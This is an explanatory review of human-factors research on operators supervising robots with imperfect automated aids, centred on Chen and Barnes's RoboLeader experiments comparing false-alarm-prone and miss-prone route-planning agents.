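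At the other end of the range, Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* describes field research by Julie Adams in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots. The workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold even though that person was not searching 100 videos, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations. The robotaxi company Waymo uses looser supervision. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person, though not all of the cars are on the road at once. The assistants advise the cars and do not drive them, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), so their job is much closer to call-centre work than to monitoring many videos as RoboLeader's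 operator did.

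## False alarms and misses before RoboLeader: the gunner experiment

RoboLeader made no mistakes in the first experiment. An agent in the field would sometimes propose a detour that no robot needs, or propose nothing when a road is blocked. Psychologists had studied imperfect alarms for years before the researchers built such errors into RoboLeader. Jessie Chen had already tested some of their ideas on people who had to operate a robot and a tank gun at the same time.

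### Four outcomes and two ways to depend on an alarm

Signal detection theory classifies what an alarm does by whether there was anything to detect:

| | Something is there | Nothing is there |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | Hit | False alarm |
| Alarm stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

An alarm that relies on uncertain evidence will make some errors, and its designer can only trade false alarms against misses. A low threshold gives more false alarms and fewer misses. Designers generally prefer a low threshold, according to *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005).

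Researchers often sum up an alarm's accuracy in one figure:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all events

An aid's overall reliability doesn't show whether its errors are false alarms or misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave people one of two faulty aids for monitoring a gauge. Half of the 80 trials contained a real fault. One aid produced 40 hits, 32 false alarms and 8 correct rejections. The other produced 8 hits, 32 misses and 40 correct rejections. Both were right in 48 of the 80 trials, which made them 60% reliable. The first aid was silent only when there was no fault, but just 56% of its alerts were genuine. The second aid's alerts were all genuine, but there was a fault in 44% of the trials in which it stayed silent.

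Someone who knew these figures would use the two aids in opposite ways. Joachim Meyer supplied the terms *compliance* and *reliance* in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed them in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not checking for oneself while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance.

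### Which task suffers

The distinction leads to a prediction about people who have other work to do. If an alarm often sounds for nothing, they will respond slowly or ignore it, and the task it was meant to help with will suffer. If it often misses things, they will keep checking for themselves, and their other tasks will suffer. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found this pattern in two experiments in which 32 and 24 people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures.

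Wickens and colleagues had tracked the eyes of student pilots in a similar simulation, which makes the mechanism easier to see:

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
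| Ground targets found when less busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges as soon as it sounded, but spent more time checking them between alarms. Pilots whose aid gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots who had no alarm. The differences in performance on the ground-target task were only marginally significant, so the harm to that task is less certain than the delay in looking at the gauges.

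Pilots who got false alarms spent twice as much of their time on the gauges as those with the perfect aid. This fits the theory badly, because their aid rarely missed a failure and they should have been able to leave the gauges alone until it sounded, as the others did. Dixon and colleagues designed their 80-trial experiment, published in *Human Factors* in 2007, to test this more sensitively. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring the gauge. The researchers measured how well they kept it centred before any alert or failure occurred, when a person who relied on the aid would have ignored the gauge.

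False alarms worsened performance on both tasks. Joystick error was at least 85% larger in the false-alarm group than with a perfect aid or no aid. This group also took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alert, compared with 0.37 seconds in the group whose aid missed faults. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why false alarms also reduce reliance. The alerts may have distracted people, since the false-alarm group heard 72 and the other group heard 8. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have made people distrust the aid altogether. Finally, people may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. This last explanation seems plausible when an alert comes in nine trials out of ten, and it doesn't require that people distrusted the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues doubt it because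 people who had prepared should have decided faster, but the false-alarm group decided more slowly.

In other experiments, false alarms did less harm than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots warnings of nearby air traffic. The pilots complied less with a system that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often, but their accuracy and their performance on the other task were better.

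### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how reliable an imperfect aid must be to be worth having. They collected 35 comparisons of performance with and without such an aid. A comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if it did neither, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where an experiment had tested several levels. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. This is the source of the often-repeated rule that an aid below about 70% is worse than none.

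The US Federal Aviation Administration later needed such a threshold to judge software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, therefore redid the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Instead of scoring statistical significance, they used the effect size *d*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Their line was:

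d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

It crosses zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval is 39% to 72%, so the data do not show whether an aid with 60% reliability helps or harms. Both the gunner experiment and the later RoboLeader error experiment used 60% as a reliability level.

Rein and colleagues also found that all nine negative effects came from two studies by Dixon and his co-authors, the drone and joystick experiments. Without those studies, the line would have no crossing point. In the remaining studies, even a 67% reliable aid had a large benefit in an artificial visual search, and every experiment in which people had only one task showed a benefit. So an unreliable aid may do harm mainly when people are busy with something else, which would make the threshold relevant to robot operators. But the negative effects could also come from something particular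 to the simulations Dixon's group used, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

A single threshold also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. For the two 60% aids in the joystick experiment, Rein and colleagues calculated effects of −2.23 and −2.37 with false alarms, but −1.01 and +0.37 with misses.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined results from earlier experiments to look at alerts and silence separately. People more often followed alerts without checking them when a larger share of the alerts was genuine, and more often trusted silence when a larger share of the silences was correct. Schuler also describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which most alarms were false. Participants ignored many alarms when they couldn't check them and far fewer when they could, but they began ignoring alarms again when their other task became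 more demanding.

The newest meta-analyses cover human–AI collaboration in general and give little support to a universal threshold. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) warns against applying its average to any particular use, because the experiments it combines differ so much in people, systems and tasks. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that joint performance tended to be better in studies that told people afterwards whether they were right, a factor that reliability doesn't capture. Such feedback isn't enough on its own, though, because the joystick experiment flashed the screen green or red after every trial and false alarms still did damage.

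Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, found that operators of robot teams resolved more robot failures when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable. Comparing these two levels doesn't show whether the 50% reliable automation was better than no automation.

### A gunner who also runs a robot

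In the mid-2000s, the US Army was planning a tank with a commander, a driver and a gunner, but nobody whose main job was to operate the platoon's ground robot. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner was overloaded least often, and so seemed the best choice to operate the robot. In some runs, however, the gunner stopped looking for enemies around the tank in order to deal with the robot, which could be catastrophic in combat.

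Chen and her colleagues ran three experiments on this combined job. In the first, people found fewer targets around the tank when they also had a robot to look after. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports that in the second, cues that pointed reliably to every enemy improved performance on all the tasks. But people noticed fewer civilians, whom the cues did not cover. In the third experiment, which the same report describes in full, the cues were unreliable.

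The participants were 24 students at the University of Central Florida, 20 men and 4 women. After about two and a half hours of training, each did three simulated 15-minute drives past ten enemies and ten civilians. They turned the gunner's view with a joystick, fired at the enemies and called out the civilians. A recorded voice asked a question every 33 seconds, such as which direction the enemy was from the robot.

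The robot task changed from one drive to the next. In one drive, participants only watched the robot's video and called out targets. In another, the robot drove itself, and they examined its still images and marked targets on a map. In the third, they also had to steer it.

The cues gave the direction of a supposed enemy through an on-screen icon and a belt with eight vibrating elements. Half of the participants got cues for all ten enemies plus eight false alarms. The other half got cues for two enemies and no false alarms, so the system missed the other eight. These numbers were a quarter of those in the joystick experiment, and the reliability was again 60%.

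That percentage is somewhat arbitrary in a continuous drive. Chen and Terrence count ten occasions with no enemy, but they don't explain what distinguishes these ten from all the other moments when nothing was there. If they had counted a hundred, the same cues would have been 93% reliable. Rein and colleagues found a similar problem in many of the studies they reviewed, which is another reason not to take the 70% rule too literally.

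### Opposite results for two kinds of people

Chen and Terrence do not report a significant overall difference between the two kinds of cue. The difference appeared when they divided people by perceived attentional control, which they measured with a 21-item questionnaire. People rated how often statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another" applied to them. The table gives the average share of enemies found in each group, from the figures in the report's appendix:

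| Robot task | False alarms, low control (5 people) | False alarms, high control (7) | Misses, low control (7) | Misses, high control (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | 82% | 74% | 60% | 62% |
| Robot drives itself | 66% | 47% | 49% | 60% |
| Steering the robot | 72% | 59% | 40% | 64% |
| Average | 73% | 60% | 50% | 62% |

People with low attentional control did better when the cues gave false alarms than when they missed enemies. Chen and Terrence conclude that the opposite was true of people with high control. They found a similar reversal in the robot task, which the cues did not help with directly. There was no reversal in spotting civilians. People with high control spotted more civilians when the cues missed enemies than when they gave false alarms, while people with low control did about equally well with both. Chen and Terrence report this difference between the groups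 as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic, F(1, 16) = 3.602, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

Their explanation is that people with low attentional control find it hard to do several things at once, so they depend on whatever help they have. This works well if the cues cover every enemy, apart from some needless looking around, but if the cues miss most enemies, people who wait for them don't look often enough. In the group with misses, the low-control participants found fewer enemies when they had to steer the robot than when they only watched its video, while the high-control participants found about the same number either way. With only 12 people in that group, this trend was not significant.

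On this account, people with high attentional control trust their own ability to switch between tasks. They keep searching when the cues miss enemies, but when some alerts are false they disregard many of them, so they miss enemies that the system has correctly pointed out. They also did worse on the robot task, even though ignoring alerts should have left them more time for it. This fits the finding by Dixon and colleagues that false alarms can worsen performance on both tasks.

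Chen and Terrence could not observe this reasoning directly. They did not track eye movements, and a questionnaire showed no significant difference in trust between people with high and low control. They suggest that self-confidence also matters, because earlier research had found that people prefer manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine, but they did not measure self-confidence. The low-control group may not have relied too heavily on the cues either. These people found half of the enemies although the cues pointed to only a fifth, so they must have done a good deal of searching themselves. There was no group without cues, so we can't tell whether the cues made them search less than they otherwise would have.

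The result for people with high attentional control is weaker than the report's summary suggests. In the table, those who got false alarms found 60% of the enemies and those who got misses found 62%. The gap is larger in the report's analysis because Chen and Terrence also divided people by spatial ability, which affected how many enemies they found. This split the 24 people into eight subgroups, two of which had only one person. One of these two people, who had low attentional control and got false alarms, found every enemy in all three drives.

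If each subgroup counts equally, as the analysis appears to assume, the four averages become 83%, 53%, 49% and 70%. Some adjustment for spatial ability is reasonable, because five of the seven high-control people with false alarms had high spatial ability, compared with one of the five with misses. But counting subgroups equally gives one person as much weight as four or five others. The pattern is supported by having the same direction among people with low and high spatial ability. The poor performance of low-control people with misses is the more reliable half of the finding, because it hardly changes with the method of averaging.

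The experiment appeared again in a journal article by Chen and Terrence (2009), the book chapter *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, and the summary *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment* (2011). All three use the original 24 participants, so they don't independently check the pattern. The RoboLeader error experiment could test it on 40 different people.

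## The second experiment: an agent that raises false alarms or misses events

In the second experiment, Chen and Barnes tested faulty versions of RoboLeader. One version sometimes proposed a detour that no robot needed, and another sometimes proposed nothing when a robot's route led into a hostile area. The researchers wanted to know which fault does more harm when the supervisor has several other tasks.

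People whose agent missed events found 30% fewer insurgents than people whose agent raised false alarms, but they had better situation awareness. Chen and Barnes report these differences, with the numbers, in the results section of their 2012 journal article. In the abstract of their 2011 conference paper, Chen and colleagues report that the type of error affected target detection, route editing and situation awareness, but not which type was worse. The abstracts of the journal article and of the Army report that Chen and colleagues published in August 2011 also omit which type was worse.

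### Four faulty agents

Forty people from the Orlando area took part, 23 men and 17 women, with a mean age of 23.8. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each of four agents. Two agents were false-alarm-prone (FAP) and two were miss-prone (MP), with one of each kind 60% reliable and the other 90% reliable. The article calls them FAP60, FAP90, MP60 and MP90.

Each participant supervised four robots in two missions of about half an hour each, one in a crowded city and one in a less crowded one. Both cities had about 600 civilians, and the crowded one also had about 600 armed friendly soldiers. Participants searched for ten insurgents, whom they could normally recognise by their weapons. The soldiers made the search harder because there were twice as many people to look at and a weapon no longer identified someone as an insurgent.

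The researchers replaced the bomb search with two other tasks. Four gauges in the upper left corner of the screen moved constantly, and participants had to press a reset button whenever one went too high or too low. Every 30 seconds, a recorded voice asked a question that tested simple military reasoning or memory for call signs, and participants typed the answer. As before, they were supposed to do their best at every task.

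The researchers told participants in advance whether their agent was prone to false alarms or to misses, and described it as "fairly but not always reliable" in the 90% groups and "not always reliable" in the 60% groups. The training used an agent with the same fault. Someone with an FAP agent could therefore decide from the start to ignore the map until the agent made a proposal, and someone with an MP agent could decide to keep checking the map. Operators in the field would first have to discover how their agent tends to fail.

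Participants could also check any new route RoboLeader proposed just by looking on the map for a red or blue square that explained it. Every real event put its square there, and a false proposal came without one.

This check always gave the right answer because the researchers had put errors into RoboLeader's proposals but not into the map. An MP agent could therefore miss a red square that was plainly visible on the operator's screen. This is an odd way for a route planner to fail. A real one would more often fail because someone had given it bad information, and then the map might well contain the same mistake.

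### What 60% and 90% meant

Both FAP60 and MP60 were 60% reliable, but FAP60 proposed a route for every real event and MP60 did so for only two out of ten. The 60% figure is therefore not the share of real events that each agent dealt with properly. The table gives the counts for one mission.

| | FAP60 | FAP90 | MP60 | MP90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Real events with a proposal | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
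| Real events missed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| False proposals | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 1 | 4 (inferred) | 10 (inferred) | 10 (inferred) |
| Hit rate (proposals for real events ÷ real events) | 100% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Share of proposals that were valid | 5/9 = 56% | 5/6 = 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall reliability | 6/10 | 9/10 | 12/20 | 18/20 |

For FAP60, Chen and Barnes list five hits, four false alarms, no misses and one correct rejection (called a "correct silence" in the table), so six of the ten responses were correct. For FAP90, they list only five hits and one false alarm, but four correct rejections would make nine of ten responses correct.

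For the MP agents, they mention no correct rejections. Counting only the ten real events, MP60 was 20% reliable and MP90 was 80% reliable, so neither label fits. The labels do fit if the researchers also counted a number *c* of occasions when nothing happened and RoboLeader stayed silent:

MP60: (2 + c) ÷ (10 + c) = 0.6

MP90: (8 + c) ÷ (10 + c) = 0.9

Both equations give c = 10. This value is an inference, but the same whole number is unlikely to solve both equations by chance. It also matches the gunner experiment, where the miss-prone cues pointed out two enemies, missed eight and correctly gave no alert ten times.

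The false-alarm-prone cues in the gunner experiment had ten hits, eight false alarms and two correct rejections, and FAP60 has half of each. The researchers apparently reused their earlier design but halved the counts in the false-alarm-prone condition, perhaps because 18 proposals in half an hour seemed too many. Participants with FAP60 therefore had nine proposals to deal with, close to the ten events for participants with MP60. But the FAP groups had only five real events per mission, compared with ten for the MP groups.

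The calculation also shows that the label is a poor guide to what an operator would experience, because nobody notices the ten occasions on which nothing happened. An operator would have seen MP60 miss four out of five events, and FAP60 miss none but get nearly half of its proposals wrong. The researchers described both agents to participants as "not always reliable".

### Better search with false alarms, better awareness with misses

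The averages in the next table combine both reliability levels and both levels of crowding, and come from the figures in the journal article. The last column gives partial eta squared, a measure of effect size. It is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis.

| | FAP agents | MP agents | Effect of error type |
|---|---|---|---|
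| Routes handled | 96.7% | 71.0% | 0.82 |
| Insurgents found (of 10) | 83.5% | 58.8% | 0.57 |
| SA questions answered correctly | 20.0% | 34.5% | 0.20 |
| Time to reset a gauge | 4.2 s | 3.6 s | none reported |
| Recorded questions answered correctly | 84.3% | 84.8% | none reported |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.3 | 76.1 | none reported |

The difference in insurgents found is large, about two and a half out of ten, and very unlikely to be due to chance even with 20 people in each group. Situation awareness, by contrast, was better with an MP agent, but people with one still answered only about a third of the questions correctly. In the first experiment, people with four robots answered nearly half correctly.

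These results agree with half of the theory about imperfect alarms. The theory predicts that misses harm a person's other tasks, and they did harm the search for insurgents. It also predicts that false alarms harm the task the agent supports, which here was re-routing. But false alarms appeared to help re-routing, because the FAP groups handled far more routes.

The reliability level mattered less than the type of error. People handled more routes with agents that were 90% reliable than with agents that were 60% reliable (partial eta squared 0.18) and rated their workload lower (0.12), but they did not find significantly more insurgents. They did find fewer insurgents in the crowded city (0.26), where the workload also felt higher (0.18).

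Every group worked with a faulty agent, so the experiment can rank the four agents but can't show whether any of them was better than having no agent. That comparison would have been especially useful for the 60% agents, which fall below the supposed 70% threshold for useful automation.

### The two groups' route scores measure different things

The effect on routes is the largest in the experiment and the hardest to interpret. In the text, Chen and Barnes describe the measure as the percentage of routes that participants edited, but in the table they call it the percentage correct. For the MP groups, it must be the share of the ten real events for which the robot got a new route, but for the FAP groups it apparently means something else.

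The score for the FAP groups must have included the false proposals. The four group averages, one for each combination of reliability and crowding, are 95.0%, 95.6%, 97.8% and 98.3%. Ten people with five real events each produce 50 outcomes, so an average based on real events alone would be a multiple of 2%, and none of the four is. The averages do fit the total number of proposals. In FAP60, ten people with nine proposals each produce 90 outcomes, and 95.6% and 97.8% are 86 and 88 out of 90. In FAP90, ten people with six proposals each produce 60 outcomes, and 95.0% and 98.3% are 57 and 59 out of 60.

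The score can be read in two ways. If "correct" meant accepting valid proposals and rejecting false ones, people checked the map and almost always judged the proposals correctly. If the score counted edited routes, as the text suggests, people changed the robots' routes nearly every time RoboLeader proposed it, even when there was no reason to, which would suggest they accepted proposals without checking them. Chen and Barnes appear to mean the first, because they write that people could easily verify the proposals. But they do not report separately how often people followed false proposals, which is basic information for evaluating an agent that raises false alarms.

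The results show no sign of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding because too many alarms were false. Across both missions, the FAP60 group responded incorrectly to 6 of its 180 proposals. Even if all six were valid proposals that people ignored, the group still acted on 94 of the 100 valid ones. For the FAP90 group, the same calculation gives at least 96 out of 100.

The comparison with the MP groups is much less informative. A person who only accepted every proposal would have dealt with all of the real events under either FAP agent, 80% under MP90 and 20% under MP60. Most of the gap between the error types therefore came from the agents rather than the participants. Higher reliability helped only the MP groups, whose score rose from 66% with MP60 to 76% with MP90. Both FAP groups averaged about 97%.

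The MP60 group did rather well considering how little help the agent gave. Its members handled 6.6 of the 10 events on average, although RoboLeader had proposed routes for only two. They must therefore have noticed and dealt with at least 4.6 of the 8 events that it missed, or 58%, while searching four videos, watching four gauges and answering questions.

The MP90 group would have handled more events by accepting every proposal. RoboLeader proposed valid routes for eight events, but people handled only 7.6 on average. They must have left an average of at least 0.4 valid proposals unused, and more if they also caught some of the events that RoboLeader missed. If they caught those events at the same rate as the MP60 group, they acted on only about four in five valid proposals.

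Chen and Barnes do not comment on this shortfall. Perhaps the scoring rejected routes that came too late or went the wrong way. People may also have been so busy that they overlooked some proposals, or they may have changed good ones for the worse. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes another experiment in the same simulator that provides some evidence for this last possibility. A robot stopped when pedestrians crossed its path and suggested what to do next under the rules of engagement. In one condition, the operator had to approve or change each suggestion, as with RoboLeader. In another, the robot went ahead unless the operator overrode it. When the robot was highly reliable, operators wrongly second-guessed it more often if they had to approve every suggestion.

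That experiment doesn't explain why the FAP groups, who used the same button to approve routes, had almost no shortfall. People with an MP90 agent also had no reason to doubt its proposals, since its only known fault was failing to report events. Overload seems a better explanation, since they had twice as many real events to deal with as either FAP group.

### Did watching the map cost people the insurgents?

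Chen and Barnes attribute the poorer search to where people looked. An MP agent might miss an event at any moment, so its user had to keep scanning the map for new icons, which left less time for watching the videos. The better situation awareness fits this explanation, because several of the questions were about the map, such as which areas the robots had already searched.

The explanation is plausible, and the eye-tracking study by Wickens and colleagues supports it. Pilots in that study spent more time checking the gauges when the aid tended to miss failures. Chen and Barnes did not track eye movements in this experiment, so they had to infer from the scores where people were looking.

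Other results support this explanation less well. The article reports no difference between the error types in how often people clicked on the robots' videos, although people who spent more time on the map should have clicked less often. Clicks did fall in the crowded city. The MP groups also answered as many of the recorded questions correctly as the FAP groups, and reset the gauges slightly faster. If scanning the map used up attention in general, they should have done somewhat worse on these tasks too.

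This doesn't rule out the explanation. The questions came by voice, so people didn't have to look anywhere to notice them, and resetting a gauge takes only a glance and a click. Searching a video takes much longer, because a person has to enlarge it and examine everyone in the picture. So performance on the video search might be the first to drop when people also have to attend to the map.

A more serious problem is that the MP groups differed in more than their agent's errors. They had twice as many real events, so they had to re-route robots twice as often. People aren't searching a video while they decide which robot to send to a blue square, even if RoboLeader has helped. The extra events may also have improved the MP groups' situation awareness without any extra scanning. Some of the questions in the first experiment were about recent route changes, and people who change more routes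 have more reason to think about them.

The extra events could even have reduced the number of insurgents that came into view. Each change sends a robot down different streets, and a diversion to a high-priority area can leave part of the old route unsearched. With ten changes instead of five among the four robots, more insurgents might have been on streets that no robot visited. Chen and Barnes do not report how many insurgents came into view in each condition.

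The FAP groups also received a ready-made route for every real event, whereas people with MP60 had to draw eight routes from scratch and people with MP90 two. The poorer search could therefore come mainly from this manual work rather than from watching the map.

Chen and Barnes reject this last objection. They point out that the MP60 group had to draw four times as many routes as the MP90 group but did not find significantly fewer insurgents. In the first experiment, too, people who planned all six routes themselves found about as many targets as people who had a perfect RoboLeader. Chen and Barnes conclude that the number of manual edits was not the crucial factor.

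The comparison between the two MP groups is a weak test by itself. The MP60 group found 55% of the insurgents and the MP90 group found 62.5%, but with ten people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is around ten percentage points either way. The extra edits could have had no effect or a fairly large one.

But the scores support Chen and Barnes better than the significance test does. If the six extra edits caused the whole 7.5-point difference, each edit lowered the score by 1.25 points. Without its remaining two edits, the MP90 group would then have scored 65%, still more than 18 points below the FAP average of 83.5%. Manual edits could explain the gap only if the first two lowered the score far more than the next six. So drawing routes was probably a minor cause at most.

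This argument doesn't answer the objection about the number of events. Both MP groups had ten real events per mission and both FAP groups had five, so comparing MP60 with MP90 can't show the effect of the five extra events. The first experiment can't either, because people with and without RoboLeader had the same six events.

At the 60% level, people had a similar number of items to handle with either agent, nine proposals with FAP and ten events with MP. At the 90% level, they had six and ten. If the number of items were the main cause of the poorer search, the gap between FAP and MP should have been wider at 90% than at 60%, but the article reports no such interaction. This evidence is indirect, however, and groups of ten would have revealed only a very large interaction. A false proposal that takes one glance at the map is also less work than a real event.

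The first experiment also gives some support to Chen and Barnes's view. People without an agent were in the same position as if RoboLeader had missed every event, yet they did almost as well in the search. But a sound or a flashing video alerted them to each event. Chen and Barnes write that the MP groups in the second experiment had to scan the map for new icons, which suggests that nothing else alerted them to a missed event. If so, having to notice events without help may be what hurt their search. This evidence is only suggestive, because the missions also differed in other ways, especially in the extra tasks.

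Researchers could settle this fairly easily by giving both kinds of agent ten real events, as the gunner experiment did with its ten enemies, and adding a group with an MP agent and a sound for every new icon. If watching the map is the problem, the sound should restore most of the lost performance. That result would also help designers, because adding a sound to a map is much easier than building a planner that never misses an event.

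### People trusted both kinds of agent about equally

After the two missions, participants filled in a questionnaire about RoboLeader's usability and their trust in it. They rated 22 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, for instance that the system was dependable or that its display could be deceptive. Trust did not differ significantly between the FAP and MP groups.

This is surprising because half of the people in the MP groups had an agent that missed eight events out of ten, while nobody in the FAP groups had one that missed any. One might also have expected false alarms to damage trust more, since they are easier to notice than misses, as Dixon and colleagues had suggested after their joystick experiment.

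The instructions may partly explain the similar trust scores. People with FAP60 and MP60 heard the same description of their agent's reliability, as did people with FAP90 and MP90. If they answered the questionnaire partly from that description, the two error types would get similar scores regardless of how the agents behaved. Comparing trust in the 60% and 90% agents would help test this, but the article doesn't report that comparison. With 20 people for each error type, the experiment could also have failed to detect a moderate difference.

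Even so, operators' results in the search for insurgents differed greatly between the two agents, although trust in the two was equal, so trust ratings would have been a poor way to choose between them. Barnes and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the experiment with pedestrians. Operators trusted the robot more when they had to approve its suggestions than when it acted entirely on its own, but the decisions were worse.

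### When false alarms are tolerable

The second experiment seems to contradict earlier research, in which false alarms often did at least as much harm as misses. Barnes and colleagues think the results differ because RoboLeader's alerts were easier to check. Its map was on the same screen as everything else, so people could see at a glance whether a proposal had a matching icon. In the gunner experiment, the gunner's view and the robot display were on separate monitors, which Chen and Barnes suggest made it harder to look from one to the other.

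They use this to explain why only half of the earlier pattern returned. People with low attentional control again did worse than others when the automation missed events. But people with high attentional control, who had seemed to disregard many of the false cues in the gunner experiment, coped well with RoboLeader's false proposals. The explanation makes sense, although no experiment in the series varied only the number of monitors. The two tasks also differed in urgency. A gunner who checks a false cue has to turn the view away from other enemies, while a robot usually keeps driving during the second or two its supervisor takes to look at a map.

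Barnes and colleagues derive a guideline from these results. When an agent is not completely reliable, it can be relatively efficient to let it err towards false alarms, as long as they are easy to check and not too numerous. For a route planner, this would mean setting a low threshold for proposing a detour and showing the reason for it on the map.

The guideline is sensible, but the experiment tested it under very favourable conditions, because checking the map was easy and its icons were never wrong. If a mistaken report made RoboLeader propose a detour and also put a red square on the map, the operator would find the square and approve the detour. By checking the map, the operator could then catch only the planner's own errors, and would need another source, such as a robot's video of the street, to catch errors in the reports.

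The experiment also does not show how many false alarms are too many. Even the worst agent made four false proposals in half an hour, or one every seven or eight minutes. The false-alarm group in the joystick experiment, which did badly on both tasks, heard 72 alerts in 80 short trials. The share of valid alerts was 56% both for that group and with FAP60, so a designer who looked only at that percentage would miss that the joystick group was interrupted constantly, while FAP60 caused only an occasional unnecessary glance. An agent that re-plans for eight robots, or for a longer and more eventful mission, could interrupt its supervisor more often without becoming less accurate.

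## The third experiment: surrounding a moving target

In the third experiment, people used the robots to trap a truck that kept moving through the city. A plan could become useless as soon as the truck turned a corner, whereas a good detour around the fixed roadblocks in the first two experiments stayed good until the robot had driven it. Chen and Barnes describe the third experiment in a 2012 article in *Ergonomics*, which the Army Research Laboratory volume reprints. This time they varied how much of the planning RoboLeader did.

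Twenty-eight people took part, 25 men and 3 women, with a mean age of 21.4. None had military experience, and 20 played video games at least weekly. Each person had four ground robots to chase the truck, which drove at about 3 miles per hour. A simulated drone followed the truck from above and relayed its position to the map, where a red arrow showed the truck's direction. To trap the truck, a person had to block the road it was on with at least two robots.

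The robots had to stay out of hostile areas during the chase, and participants had to search the four videos for armed insurgents. Each mission lasted about 20 minutes. If a participant trapped the truck sooner, it drove past one of the robots, and the participant had to adjust the plan to block it again. This kept the time spent on the task the same for everyone.

### Four levels of assistance

Each person did four missions, one at each level of assistance, in varied order. The first experiment had compared separate groups with and without RoboLeader, so this design is a better test of what the agent contributed.

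| Level of assistance | What the person did | What RoboLeader did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Placed every waypoint for each robot | Nothing |
| Waypoint completion | Chose an end point for each robot | Filled in the route |
| Waypoint completion with feedback display | Chose an end point for each robot | Filled in the route and displayed scores for the plan |
| Full automation | Accepted, rejected or changed each plan | Chose the end points, filled in the routes and displayed the scores |

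"Full automation" is a slightly misleading name because, as in the earlier experiments, the robots followed a new plan only after the person had approved or changed it.

### How RoboLeader planned the trap

Chen and colleagues explain the method in their 2011 report. RoboLeader repeated four steps throughout the mission:

1. Find the intersections from which a robot could approach the truck, and identify those through which the truck could escape. In the report's example, there are four approaches, and three of them are escape routes.
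2. Calculate a path from every robot to every one of these intersections. Four robots and four intersections give 16 paths.
3. Send the robot with the shortest path to its intersection, then the next closest robot, until every robot has a destination. The escape routes come first, and any robot left over follows the truck from behind.
4. Start again with the truck's new position and heading.

Taking the closest robot first is simple, but it doesn't always close the trap soonest. Suppose that two robots have to block two intersections, at these distances in blocks:

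| | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 3 |
| Robot B | 3 | 6 |

RoboLeader's rule sends robot A to intersection 1, because that is the shortest path. Robot B then has to drive six blocks to intersection 2, and the truck can escape through that intersection until robot B arrives. If the robots swapped destinations, each would drive three blocks and the trap would close in half the time. Someone looking at the map could notice this and change the plan.

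### A score for the plan

The feedback display was a set of bars below the map. A horizontal bar showed the entrapment score, the percentage of the truck's escape routes that the current plan would block:

entrapment score = 100 × escape routes with a robot assigned ÷ all escape routes

If the truck has two ways out and the plan sends a robot to each, the score is 100, wherever the other two robots are. If the truck has four ways out, the same two robots give a score of only 50. The score could therefore fall when the truck turned, even if nobody had changed the plan.

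The 2011 report describes a score that counts a robot as soon as the plan assigns it to an escape route. By that description, the score measured only how well the plan covered the exits, and a robot that would arrive long after the truck had gone would raise it as much as one already in position.

Each of the four robots had a vertical bar that was green when the robot was getting closer to the truck and red when it was moving away. According to the report, the bar's value was 100 × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the robot's heading and a straight line to the truck. A robot driving straight at the truck scored 100, one driving at right angles to that line scored 0, and one driving directly away scored −100. According to the article, the value also depended on distance. A red bar did not necessarily mean a bad route, because in a city a robot may have to drive away from the truck for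 a block or two to get around a hostile area or reach the right street.

### Fewer people failed when they had help

| | Manual | Waypoint completion | Waypoint completion with display | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the truck was first trapped | 14.2 min | 8.9 min | 10.7 min | 9.7 min |
| People who trapped the truck | 63% | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Insurgents found | 46.5% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 43.6% |
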